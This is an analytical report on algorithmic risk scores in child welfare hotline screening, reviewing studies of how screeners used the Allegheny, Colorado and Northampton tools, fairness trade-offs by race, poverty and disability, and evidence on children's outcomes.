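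Unexpected changes in the score led some staff to distrust the tool. One screener told the researchers that the allegation had no effect on the score, then added new allegations to a report and watched the score rise. A supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information.

Staff who overrode a score usually cited something the model could not take into account. In one case, a father's record seemed to have pushed up the score, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child. In another, the score was low, but the caller described a possibly dangerous visiting relative whom the tool had not included. Staff also discounted scores that seemed to result from separated parents reporting each other. These accounts support the idea that screeners in the glitch studies were checking scores against other information. But Kawakami and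 colleagues did not examine how the children fared, and people tend to remember the times they think they were right.

Several staff said they sometimes followed a high score against their own judgment. One supervisor described screeners asking, "Do I have to assign this?" Managers reviewed overrides at monthly meetings, and staff felt there was such a thing as too many, although nobody had announced a limit. Staff also found the required written explanations tedious and suspected that nobody used them.

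This matters for interpreting the glitch studies, because an investigation that follows a mistaken flag looks the same in the data whether the supervisor trusted the score or wanted to avoid an argument with management. Better training might reduce misplaced trust, but it would not reduce the pressure from management. The county has a reason to track overrides, since a default has little effect if staff can ignore it without explanation. The pressure also had limits, since staff still often overrode the high-risk protocol.

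Some disagreements with the score were about its purpose rather than its accuracy, because staff wanted to know whether a child was safe now. One supervisor gave the example of truant 15- and 16-year-olds, whose records could produce a high score even though missing school did not put them in danger.

Staff asked for several changes:

- a list of the main factors behind each score
- a way to see how the score would change if they removed a person or a fact
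- training in how the model works
- useful answers when they reported a score that looked wrong

Secrecy had not stopped staff from manipulating the score, although the risk of manipulation is the argument against telling them more. One participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when recording a call, so as not to raise the score unfairly.

Fogliato and colleagues raise a better objection, which is that screeners shown a list of factors on the screen might have trusted it and stopped opening the files, where the correct information was. The list might also have helped them spot the glitch, because they would have seen that earlier reports were missing. A county could test the list on past reports before adding it to the screen for live ones.

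### What Colorado teams said when they saw a score

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, *Sociological Science*, January 2026) uses word-for-word transcripts of screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, rather than interviews, which depend on what people remember and are willing to say. The county had recently introduced its model and randomly chose which teams could see the score. It filmed 52 meetings, and the 41 usable recordings covered 207 reports.

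Teams spent about 12 minutes on a report. They read the family's history, then the caller's account, and discussed what to do. Teams with access to the tool looked at the score only after this discussion. The researchers found three typical reactions.

When the score matched the team's view, someone remarked on it and the team moved on. The researchers found no case in which a team questioned a score that supported its decision, even though a score can match a team's decision for bad reasons.

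Teams dismissed scores in the middle of the range, which gave them no direction because they had no cut-off in mind. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed the predicted chance of removal, which was under 5 percent for scores below 9 and 35 percent for a score of 20, but teams discussed only the score. The percentages could have helped them choose a cut-off. For example, a team that considers a missed removal as bad as 19 needless visits should investigate above a 5 percent risk, so for that team even an 8 is a reason to close the report, unless the call suggests otherwise.

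When the score contradicted the team's judgment, members usually blamed the model's limits, saying that it gave too much weight to the past or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it lacked context. Some of these explanations were sound. The model did not include the caller's account, so the score could not reflect a recent injury or a new step-parent in the home. But one worker attributed a low score to the family having only a single drink-driving charge in its history, although the model contained no data on parents' criminal records.

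The larger problem is that a team can explain away almost any unwelcome score this way. A model that uses only history always lacks context, even when its score is right, so pointing out this limitation doesn't help a team decide whether a particular score is wrong.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports on which a score changed the decision. In one, the team had decided to close a report of physical abuse, but after seeing a score of 16 it reconsidered whether the child's cuts might have come from scratching. In the other, the team had planned to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open report. After seeing a score of 20, a worker contacted the colleagues handling the open report and suggested combining the two. No team dropped a planned investigation because of a low score.

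The researchers don't say how many reports teams saw a score for. If it was about half of the 207, the score changed roughly 2 percent of those decisions. That could still be worthwhile if the two children were in danger, but the transcripts don't show what happened to them.

The researchers also found no statistical association between scores and decisions, but this is weak evidence because the sample is small. They estimated that the odds of an investigation could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.8 times as high when the score was 10 points higher. Even an association wouldn't prove that scores influenced decisions, since a team might investigate high-scoring families for reasons other than the score.

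The setting may also have reduced the score's influence. The tool was new, staff had three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials. The teams also knew researchers would study the recordings. In the larger Colorado trial that *Better Together?* describes, access to the score changed which children teams investigated, so the reaction in Douglas County's early meetings may not be typical of other places or later years.

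### Mornings with the score, afternoons without it

Haim and Vaithianathan measured the score's influence on a larger scale. In the western county they studied, teams could see scores in morning sessions but not in afternoon ones because of a technical limitation. The researchers had about 130,000 records, one for each child on each report, from October 2020 to September 2023. The county introduced the score in December 2021.

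The researchers conclude that the score had modest effects. Teams with access to it investigated fewer low-risk reports and sent more of the low-risk cases they accepted to the informal track, while decisions on high-risk reports barely changed. The effects faded even as teams consulted the score more often. The researchers suggest that staff may have already learned what they could from the score or learned to disregard it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate.

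The usual way to analyse such a situation is to calculate

$$\text{effect}=(\text{morning}_{\text{after}}-\text{morning}_{\text{before}})-(\text{afternoon}_{\text{after}}-\text{afternoon}_{\text{before}})$$

where each term is the share of reports that teams investigated. Subtracting the earlier rates removes any lasting difference between morning and afternoon sessions. If morning teams had always investigated 5 percentage points more reports, for example, the calculation would not credit that gap to the score.

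But the county's time records were unreliable, so the researchers could not tell morning from afternoon sessions before December 2021. The paper presents this calculation as its method, but its limitations section acknowledges that the unreliable times made it impossible. Adjusting for the supervisor, the date and the type of report helps but can't replace the missing comparison. The estimates are also based on far fewer than 130,000 records, and the paper's tables show effects in opposite directions.

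| Comparison, before any adjustment | Records | Investigated with the score | Investigated without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning and afternoon sessions after the introduction | 12,243 | 48% | 37% |
| Teams that used the score and teams that didn't | 12,243 | 46% | 39% |
| The same comparison in the main analysis | 6,845 | 45% | 52% |
| Score available and not available, in the appendix | 22,792 | 44% | 47% |

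In both comparisons of use, 45 or 46 percent of the reports on which teams used the score were investigated. The rate for the comparison reports was 39 percent in one and 52 percent in the other, and the paper doesn't explain why. Some of these differences could come from which reports each sample includes, or from teams choosing when to consult the score.

The text has similar problems. The results section attributes a lower overall investigation rate mainly to more investigations of low-risk reports, which would raise the rate. The discussion says that use of the score was associated with fewer later reports about the same children, but one table shows more (56 percent against 51 percent within 720 days) and another shows fewer. Even the shift to the informal track depends on the analysis. With all the adjustments, the lowest-risk reports were 6 percentage points more likely to go to a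 formal investigation when teams used the score, and 8 points less likely to go to the informal track.

The study therefore doesn't settle whether the score raised or lowered the number of investigations, and its finding about low-risk families needs confirmation. Vaithianathan also has a stake in the result. The county's model has the same number of variables and training records as the Douglas County model that she and her colleagues built. A developer would hope to report larger, lasting effects, so bias in the tool's favour seems unlikely to explain the finding that the effects were modest and faded. An independent team with reliable session times could still check the other findings.

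One part of the study does not depend on the missing times. Scores appeared on screen in five coloured categories, and the researchers compared reports just below and just above each boundary, where the predicted risk was similar but the colour differed. At the boundary between orange and red, the two highest categories, teams investigated a larger share of the reports on the red side and sent more of them to a formal investigation. Two other boundaries made no difference. At the boundary between the two lowest categories, teams investigated a smaller share of the reports on the higher-risk side, which is hard to explain and might be chance. The result at the red boundary fits the behaviour of the Douglas County teams, who took notice of the score mainly when it was extreme.

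A similar pattern appeared at a later stage, in a trial in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 reports over 14 months. The trial randomised whether supervisors of investigations saw a score with the usual case records. Supervisors who saw it arranged more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. They may have found a high score easier to act on than hotline screeners do, because they could compare it with what an investigator had learned about the family.

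## Whether errors fall unequally by race, poverty and disability

By age 18, 53 percent of Black children and 28 percent of White children in the United States have gone through a maltreatment investigation, and 10 percent and 5 percent, respectively, have spent time in foster care (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023, *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*). The gap could mean that more Black children are in danger, for instance because more of them are poor, that agencies treat Black and White children in the same danger differently, or both. A risk score can widen or narrow the gap, and it can also make more mistakes about one group than another. To find out whether it does, researchers first have to define equal treatment.

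### Equal calibration, equal error rates and unwarranted disparity

A score has *equal calibration* if a given value means the same risk in every group. For example, Black and White children who score 18 should later enter foster care at the same rate. A score has *equal error rates* if, in every group, it flags the same share of children who stay at home (the false positive rate) and misses the same share of children who enter foster care (the false negative rate).

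No imperfect score can meet both requirements when the outcome is more common in one group than in another. The table shows why, using invented numbers for two groups of 1,000 investigated children and a score that is either high or low. In both groups, 40 percent of high scorers and 10 percent of low scorers enter foster care, so the score is equally calibrated for both.

| | Group A | Group B |
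|---|---|---|
| Enter foster care | 220 | 160 |
| High score, enter foster care | 160 | 80 |
| High score, stay at home | 240 | 120 |
| Low score, enter foster care | 60 | 80 |
| Low score, stay at home | 540 | 720 |
| False positive rate | 240/780 = 31% | 120/840 = 14% |
| False negative rate | 60/220 = 27% | 80/160 = 50% |

Among families whose children would have stayed at home, those in group A are twice as likely as those in group B to get a high score. Among children who will enter foster care, those in group B are almost twice as likely as those in group A to get a low score. Nobody has treated the groups differently, and a given score means the same thing in both.

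The arithmetic is general. If *p* is the share of a group with the outcome, then

$$\text{false positive rate}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times\text{recall}$$

If two groups have the same precision and the same recall but a different *p*, their false positive rates must differ. Adjusting the cut-off for one group doesn't solve the problem. To raise group B's recall to group A's 73 percent, an agency would have to flag 364 of group B's low-scoring children, only 36 of whom would enter foster care. Group B's false positive rate would rise from 14 to 53 percent.

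Screeners have a strong interest in equal calibration, because without it a score of 18 would mean something different depending on the child's race. Equal error rates matter greatly to families because they determine whom the mistakes affect. The 12 parents and social workers whom Cheng and colleagues interviewed slightly preferred equal error rates to either leaving race and similar attributes out of the model or flagging the same share of every group. Twelve people are too few to settle the question, and they disagreed a good deal when they judged individual cases.

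Both standards also rely on an imperfect outcome label. If caseworkers remove children from one group too readily, a score that predicts those removals can still pass the calibration test.

*Unwarranted disparity* is an attempt to get around this. It is the difference in how often an agency acts on children of different races who have the same potential for maltreatment if they stay at home. If *D* is 1 when screeners investigate, and *Y*\* is 1 when the child would suffer maltreatment at home, then

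$$\Delta(y)=P(D=1\mid Y^*=y,\ \text{Black})-P(D=1\mid Y^*=y,\ \text{White})$$

and the overall figure is an average of Δ(1) and Δ(0), weighted by how many children are in each situation. Δ(1) is a gap in recall and Δ(0) is a gap in false positive rates, so this is the equal-error-rate standard applied to decisions, with danger in place of removal. It follows that a well-calibrated score can itself create unwarranted disparity. If foster care in the invented example were a perfect sign of danger, an agency that investigated every high scorer would have a gap of 23 percentage points among children in danger and 16 points among the rest.

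### Different decisions at equal danger in Michigan

Researchers can't see what would have happened at home to a child whom the agency removed. Baron and colleagues addressed this using records of more than 200,000 allegations in Michigan from 2008 to 2019. The state assigns calls to screeners, and cases to investigators, more or less at random, so each worker handles a similar mix of families. If a screener's calls almost never ended in foster care, nearly all the children on those calls would stay at home, and their later records would show how common further maltreatment is among Black and White children generally. No worker fits this exactly, so the researchers extrapolated from the workers who came closest. They counted a child as maltreated if another investigation followed within six months.

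In Michigan, screeners investigated calls about Black children 5 percentage points (8 percent) more often than calls about White children with the same potential for maltreatment. A conventional comparison, which adjusts only for recorded facts, gave a gap of 3.7 points. Investigators then placed investigated Black children in foster care 1.7 percentage points (50 percent) more often than investigated White children. Overall, a call about a Black child was 55 percent more likely to end in foster care. Screeners accounted for 13 to 19 percent of that gap and investigators for the rest, so perfectly fair screening would have left most of it.

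The gap was concentrated among children who faced further maltreatment at home. In that group, 8 percent of calls about Black children and 4 percent of calls about White children led to foster care. The difference among other children was small and could be chance. Baron and colleagues suggest that agencies may be failing to protect White children in danger, partly because investigators, most of whom are White, are less likely to remove children of their own race. They rely on the Michigan evidence that foster care helped children in borderline cases, but the Swedish evidence on removal casts doubt on whether this holds elsewhere.

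A later investigation is also a questionable proxy for maltreatment, because it requires a new call. If teachers and neighbours report Black families over less serious concerns, a Black child with a later investigation may be in less danger than a White child with one. The results were similar when the researchers used other proxies.

National data show a similar pattern. *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2024) finds that the racial gap in placement is five times larger among children with potential for further maltreatment than among the rest. The gap shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because agencies placed fewer Black children from the higher-risk group, and the researchers warn that this may have left some of those children in danger.

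*Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions*, by Baron, Doyle and colleagues, found that Michigan's investigators recorded a race that differed from the family's own description for 8 to 9 percent of Black and White children. These errors hid about 24 percent of the unwarranted disparity in placements. Studies elsewhere that use an agency's own race records may understate racial gaps for the same reason.

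### How well the Allegheny score ranks each group

For the AFST's second version, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reported an AUC of 74.4 percent for Black children (confidence interval 72.8 to 76.0) and 77.4 percent for other children (75.6 to 79.1). Given one child who entered foster care and one who did not, the model ranks them in the wrong order about 26 times in 100 if both are Black and about 23 times if neither is. The difference in AUC is probably not due to chance, because it is about 3 points with a margin of error of roughly 2.4, though the two confidence intervals overlap slightly.

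The AUC measures how well the score ranks children within each group, so it doesn't show whether a score of 18 means the same risk in both groups. The county's evidence on that is thin because it relies on the flagged children's relative risk, which was similar for Black and other children. But relative risk compares flagged with unflagged children of the same race. If 30 percent of flagged and 10 percent of unflagged children entered foster care in one group, and 15 and 5 percent did in the other, the relative risk would be 3 in both, although flagged children in the first group would be twice as likely to enter foster care as those in the second.

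The county's developers noticed a small calibration problem. Flagged children who were not Black entered foster care slightly less often than flagged Black children, which suggested that the model scored non-Black children too high. The hospital records suggest the opposite, since a high score had a weaker link with later injuries for Black children. Both findings would make sense if caseworkers and courts removed Black children at a lower level of danger, as in Michigan. But the findings don't prove this, because the hospital figures also compare children only with others in their own group.

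### What changed in Allegheny after 2016

A fairness test of the score alone doesn't show what happens when people use it. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 General Protective Services reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. They counted a report as Black if at least one child on it was Black, and as White if none was Black and at least one was White. They took the change in the investigation rate for Black reports after August 2016 and subtracted the change for White reports.

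Before screeners had the tool, they investigated reports involving Black children 10.9 percentage points more often. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller, or 31 percent. Among reports with the same score and similar allegations, callers and children, the gap was 6.4 points before the tool and fell by 3.1.

Most of the change came from reports at the top of the scale, with scores of 18 to 20, where the software proposes an investigation by default. The gap among these reports fell by 6.0 points from about 9.2. Screeners had been closing high-scoring reports about White children more often than equally high-scoring reports about Black children, and the default pushed them towards the same decision for both groups. Individual screeners also became more alike. Among 29 who had handled at least 20 reports in each period, the largest racial gaps disappeared.

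In the yearly figures, the overall gap dropped sharply when the county introduced the tool and then partly returned, but the gap among the highest scores stayed smaller.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also estimated unwarranted disparity, the gap between children in equal danger. They counted a child left at home as having been in danger if the child entered foster care within six months. Allegheny doesn't assign screeners at random, so they could only calculate a range for the gap, which was roughly 9 to 10 percentage points before the tool and 6 to 7 afterwards. By this measure, the tool narrowed the gap but left most of it.

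Removals are harder to attribute to the tool, which affects them only through the choice of whom to investigate. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.9 points from 3.7, which was significant at the 1 percent level. The researchers then added a control group of Child Protective Services reports, which the law requires the county to investigate whatever the score. If some other policy had narrowed racial gaps across the agency, it should have done so in this group too. With this control, the estimated fall was 1.7 points, or 48 percent of the gap, but it was significant only at the 10 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval was from slightly below zero to about 3.5 points, so the data are compatible with no effect and with the whole gap closing.

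Older control-group records no longer exist, which limits that comparison to 2015 onwards. The control group also differs from the General Protective Services reports that the tool affects. Caregivers' substance abuse appears in 21.5 percent of those reports and 3.5 percent of the control group's. The opioid crisis affected mainly White communities, and if it led to more removals of White children in those years, the racial gap would have shrunk even without the tool. The researchers adjusted for reports that mention drugs, but this can't account for drug cases becoming more severe.

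Two of the three researchers, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, built the AFST under contract with the county, still work with it, and have interests in a data analytics consulting company. They disclose these ties in a peer-reviewed journal, and Rittenhouse, the lead researcher, did not help develop the tool. The ties are still a reason for an independent team to repeat the analysis, since the results depend on choices about controls, time periods and definitions.

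### What the published error rates count

Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false negatives, meaning reports that screeners closed but that were followed by a removal within six months, fell by 22 percent for White children and 11 percent for Black children. In both groups, false positives fell by 4 percent when defined as investigations with no removal within six months, and by 18 percent when defined as investigations with no substantiated allegation.

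The published false positive figures make sense only as shares of all reports, so these are not the error rates defined earlier. The figures are 36 to 43 percent for the screened reports and 89 to 96 percent for the control group. As shares of investigated reports, they would be around 90 percent, since only 9.2 percent of investigated reports led to a removal within three months. As a share of reports without a removal, the control group's figure would be exactly 100 percent, because the county investigates every report in that group. The table shows the published figures beside the investigation rates, which follow from the study's totals and its estimated gaps.

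| Share of all General Protective Services reports | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigated | 39.9% | 39.2% | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Investigated, no removal within six months | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| Investigated, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |
| Closed, then a removal within six months | 1.5% | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.7% |

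The false negative rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points in both groups. As a proportion, the fall was twice as large for White children only because their rate started half as high.

A conventional false negative rate would divide the missed removals by all removals. Subtracting the second row from the first gives the investigations that led to a removal. These rose from about 3 to 3.6 percent of reports for White children and fell from about 8 to 5.6 percent for Black children. Closed reports therefore accounted for about a third of removals of White children before the tool and about a quarter afterwards. For Black children, the share rose from a little over a quarter to about a third. The calculation is rough, because it relies on a small difference between two large numbers and assumes that the study's tables cover the same reports. But it suggests that screeners missed fewer removals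 of Black children largely because fewer Black children were removed.

Caseworkers and judges may have stopped making doubtful removals of Black children, which would be good news. But such a change is hard to attribute to the tool. If the tool had improved choices about whom to investigate, a larger share of investigations should have ended in removal, yet for Black children the share fell from about 16 to 12 percent. Something else was probably changing at the same time, so the weaker result with the control group matters more than the stronger one without it.

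The 18 percent fall in unsubstantiated investigations also calls for caution, because substantiation means little for these reports. In the control group, unsubstantiated investigations rose by about 9 points for White children and 11 for Black children over the same period. Rittenhouse and colleagues take this as evidence that a general trend did not cause the improvement elsewhere. But the rise also shows that investigators' findings could change a lot for reasons unrelated to the score.

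### The tool alone, and people with the tool

A second line of research seems to contradict the first. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) concludes that the racial gap would have been 20 points if Allegheny had let the first AFST decide alone, investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. The gap was 9 points when workers made decisions using the tool. The county has never proposed letting the tool decide alone, though some critics fear that a future budget cut could lead to it.

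The county then told the researchers that their data contained errors and sent a corrected file. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) contains the new figures.

| Share of children investigated, corrected data | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
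| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone, scores of 15 and above | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The main finding held in the corrected data, but the accuracy comparison reversed. The tool alone was right more often than the workers in the original data (51.0 against 46.5 percent) and less often in the corrected data (48.4 against 50.4 percent). The researchers no longer draw a conclusion about which is more accurate.

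The cut-off of 15 affects the size of the gap. On the corrected data, it would have led to investigations of 58 percent of children, well above the share that workers chose. Counting only the group marked for mandatory investigation, the tool alone would have flagged 32.5 percent of Black children and 20.8 percent of White children, which is still a larger gap than the workers'. The result also comes from the version of the tool that included the re-report model, which the county dropped partly because it overrepresented Black children.

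Cheng and colleagues interviewed and observed workers in 2021 to learn how they had narrowed the gap. Most had not been trying to, and one supervisor called it "not the intention, just the outcome". They thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's contact with public systems, which is more common among Black families, and they discounted scores that seemed to rest on it. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so a caseworker saw no use in investigating the home. Five caseworkers considered race, to allow for biased reporting. One of them described a White 15-year-old who needed nine root canals and whose dentist had not reported the family in five years. The interviews took place three years after the period in the data, when workers were using a newer version of the tool, so they suggest reasons for the earlier pattern but don't confirm them.

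Rittenhouse and colleagues compare people who have the tool with people who don't, while Cheng and colleagues compare people who have the tool with the tool alone. A tool with a large racial gap of its own can still narrow the gap in people's decisions. As an invented example, suppose there are 100 children in each group, and 32 of the Black children and 20 of the White children have scores high enough for the default.

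| | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone investigates scores of 15 and above | 68 | 50 | 18 |
| Screeners before the tool | 24 of 32 high scorers, 26 others: 50 | 10 of 20 high scorers, 30 others: 40 | 10 |
| Screeners with the default | 24 of 32 high scorers, 26 others: 50 | 15 of 20 high scorers, 30 others: 45 | 5 |

The default leads screeners to investigate three quarters of high-scoring children in both groups. They still use their own judgment for everyone else, so their decisions don't fully reflect the larger gap in the scores. A gap of 5 remains, even though screeners now treat children with similar scores alike, because a larger share of Black children have high scores.

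The studies still differ on how much the gap changed. It fell by 0.7 points in the corrected before-and-after comparison and by 3.3 in the later study. Cheng and colleagues counted children instead of reports, started in 2015 instead of 2010 and stopped in May 2018. They also doubted that a fall could be attributed to the tool, because the county introduced it for all reports at once while other policies were changing. In the Colorado trial, which randomly assigned the score to teams, *Better Together?* found a narrower racial gap among low-scoring children, but only 4 percent of the children involved were Black.

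### Poverty

The conflict between calibration and error rates also applies to poverty. Group A in the first example could be families on Medicaid. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence that low income is a cause of maltreatment and not just correlated with it, and that racial gaps in reports and placements shrink or reverse when researchers account for income. If poor children are in more danger on average, then among families who would never have harmed a child, a well-calibrated score will flag the poor ones more often.

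Critics argue that the score reflects more than the danger that comes with poverty. Six caseworkers and three supervisors told Cheng and colleagues that the AFST scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public systems and too low if they had little. Scores that are too low get less attention. A well-off parent with an almost empty file can still be dangerous, so false negatives are probably more common among better-off children.

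The county replied, in its answers to common questions, that receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. That is a fair point about one type of record in the first version, but as a supervisor observed, other records that are more common among poor families could still raise the score. Publishing false positive and false negative rates by income, as well as the AUC, would be a clearer test. The county's methodology for the second version gives the AUC by race but not by income or disability.

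In Colorado, *Better Together?* found no gap by socioeconomic status, gender or ethnicity in which reports the teams chose to investigate. This finding doesn't show whether the score's own mistakes fell more often on poor families.

### Disability and the federal inquiry

The Associated Press obtained the lists of variables used in several agencies' algorithms and found that they measured disability status, directly or through stand-ins, along with race, poverty rates and family size. In Allegheny, disability enters the score mainly through the behavioural health records that the ACLU's auditors tested. These records cover parents who used public services but not those with the same condition who never sought treatment.

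The best-known case involves Andrew and Lauren Hackney. Lauren has an attention disorder that can affect her memory, and Andrew has lasting effects from a stroke. In the autumn of 2021, during a shortage of infant formula, their seven-month-old daughter began refusing bottles. Their paediatrician told them to take her to the emergency room, where she recovered, and the county then took her into custody. Almost two years later, the couple were still waiting for her return, according to the ABA Journal's *Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?* (December 2023–January 2024).

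Their lawyer, Robin Frank, says a caseworker told them that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk, but county rules bar caseworkers from seeing the score. Either someone broke the rule, or the caseworker or the parents misunderstood. The case also can't show that the score caused the removal, because hospital staff may have reported a dehydrated baby in terms that would have led to an investigation anyway.

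Fortune (2023) reported that several people filed civil rights complaints about the AFST in the autumn of 2022, and that by January 2023 the Justice Department was examining whether the tool discriminated against families with disabilities. Frank filed a complaint for the Hackneys, and filed or helped with others for two families affected by mental illness and recovery from addiction. She says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment to the ABA Journal, which reported no finding.

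The legal argument is based on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars state and local governments from discriminating because of disability. Robyn Powell, a law professor at the University of Oklahoma, argues that the Act rules out screening criteria that point to people with disabilities. Putnam-Hornstein answers that mental health and substance use are real risk factors, and that she and her colleagues know of no child welfare risk assessment, on paper or by computer, that leaves them out.

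A behavioural health record may predict removal well, but the same correlation would appear if agencies had removed children from disabled parents too readily in the past. An investigator can at least ask how a parent's condition affects the child's care, and a checklist can include that question. The AFST's second version recorded only whether someone had used services and how recently, so it could not distinguish a parent who is managing an illness well from one who is not. The strongest defence of the tool is that a screener can make that distinction after seeing the score, but this defence is weaker for scores of 18 and above, where the default applies.

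### Why Oregon and California stopped

Oregon's Department of Human Services stopped using its screening tool in 2022 after people raised concerns that it could disproportionately affect Black families, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon welcomed the decision, telling the ABA Journal that children's safety "cannot be left to untested algorithms". California's Department of Social Services abandoned its plans for a predictive tool partly because it was worried about racial equity. That decision did not end Los Angeles County's separate tool for supervising open investigations.

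As Rittenhouse and colleagues describe them, both agencies acted because a tool might widen the racial gap, not because they had measured an increase. That is a defensible reason to stop, since an agency needn't wait for harm. Allegheny's later results show that the harm isn't inevitable, but they can't show what would have happened in Oregon or California. Most of Allegheny's gain came from a default at the top of the scale, and the researchers warn other agencies against assuming the same result. Withdrawing a tool also returns screeners to their earlier way of making decisions, and Allegheny's screeners already had a 10.9-point gap before they had scores.

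## Whether children fared better when screeners had the score

Changing whom an agency investigates matters mainly if children come to less harm. To find out whether they do, researchers have to compare children whose screeners had a score with similar children whose screeners did not. Allegheny County began scoring all its eligible reports within a few months, so its evaluators could only compare children reported before and after the change. Researchers in Colorado and in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, later ran randomised trials, in which chance decided whose scores staff could see.

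### Allegheny before and after the tool

Jeremy Goldhaber-Fiebert and Lea Prince of Stanford University evaluated the first version of the AFST for the county. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019), they compared about 31,000 children reported between January 2015 and July 2016 with about 34,000 reported between December 2016 and May 2018. They left out the tool's first four months, when the software gave a score only if a child on the report already had a county record. Many babies have no record, even if their parents have long ones.

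The share of reported children whom screeners sent for investigation had been falling as the number of reports grew, and it largely stopped falling once screeners had the tool. A larger share of the investigated children then had a case opened or, if not, were reported again within 60 days. The evaluators treated either event as a sign that screeners had been right to send the child for investigation. Investigators never saw the score, so the increase suggests that screeners were sending them to families with more need.

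Children whose reports screeners closed were as likely to be reported again as before, though those aged four to six were slightly more likely. When the county introduced the tool, it also changed its rule on home visits. It had required a short visit before closing a report on any household with a child under seven, and it lowered that age to four. This probably explains the result for four- to six-year-olds. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the tool's effect from the effects of other changes made at the same time.

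According to FREOPP, independent evaluations of Allegheny's tool found that screening became more consistent. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince found no such change among the 11 screeners who had handled many reports both before and after the tool was introduced, but with so few screeners they could have detected only a very large change.

The same researchers later evaluated the second AFST by comparing children reported before the tool was introduced with about 20,000 reported between October 2019 and March 2021. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2023), the chance of an investigation rose by 2 percentage points overall. It fell for low-scoring children and rose substantially for high-scoring ones. In the six months after a report, re-reports were less common than before at every level of risk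 except the highest, and removals after an investigation were less common at every level.

The evaluators used Child Protective Services reports, which the county must investigate, as a control group. Re-reports rose in that group, which supports the idea that the tool helped. Removals fell there too, but by less, and the fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.801). Removals fell clearly in the other group, but that doesn't prove the two falls differ, especially as the control group held less than a fifth of the reports. Most of the later period was also during the pandemic, which the evaluators tried to adjust for.

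In the first evaluation, a new report soon after an investigation that opened no case counted as evidence that the screener had been right to call for the investigation, whereas in the second, fewer new reports after an investigation counted as success. Both interpretations are reasonable, so new reports alone don't reliably show whether children are safer.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills measured harm with hospital records instead. Their trial, reported in *Better Together?*, ran in one of Colorado's largest counties from November 1, 2020, to March 29, 2022. The first time a household was reported, software decided at random whether the screening team would see its scores. The household kept that assignment if it was reported again, so that screeners would not see a control family's scores on later reports.

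The analysis covers 4,681 children, of whom 2,583 had a score available and 2,098 did not. Teams recorded the score in at least 73 percent of the decisions for which they could see it. The share of decisions in which teams looked at the score is probably higher, since some may have looked without making a note.

Grimon and Mills counted six kinds of hospital visit that other research links to maltreatment, starting 30 days after each child entered the trial.

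| Kind of visit | Visits per 100 children without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |
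| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.142 |

The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the score had no effect. All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The abstract of the paper's January 2025 version gives a 29 percent fall in injuries, but the estimate for all 4,681 children is 21 percent.

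The researchers then combined the six counts into a harm index. For each child *i*, it starts from

$$\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}-\bar x_k}{s_k}$$

where *x* is the child's number of visits of kind *k*, and x̄ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of that number in the control group. They rescaled the result so that its standard deviation in the control group was 1. Dividing by *s* gives rare visits as much total influence as common ones, so a single visit for assault moves the index much more than a single high-priority visit.

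The harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower for children whose teams had the score (p = 0.046). For comparison, children who went into foster care during the trial had an index 0.46 higher than the rest. The overall investigation rate stayed at about 30 percent, so any benefit did not come from visiting more families.

### How firm the Colorado result is

Grimon and Mills acknowledge that they registered the six kinds of visit before the trial but not the method of combining them. Other methods give similar estimates, with p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. The highest p-value comes from counting each visit once, which is the easiest measure to understand. The result is close to the threshold for statistical significance whichever method they use.

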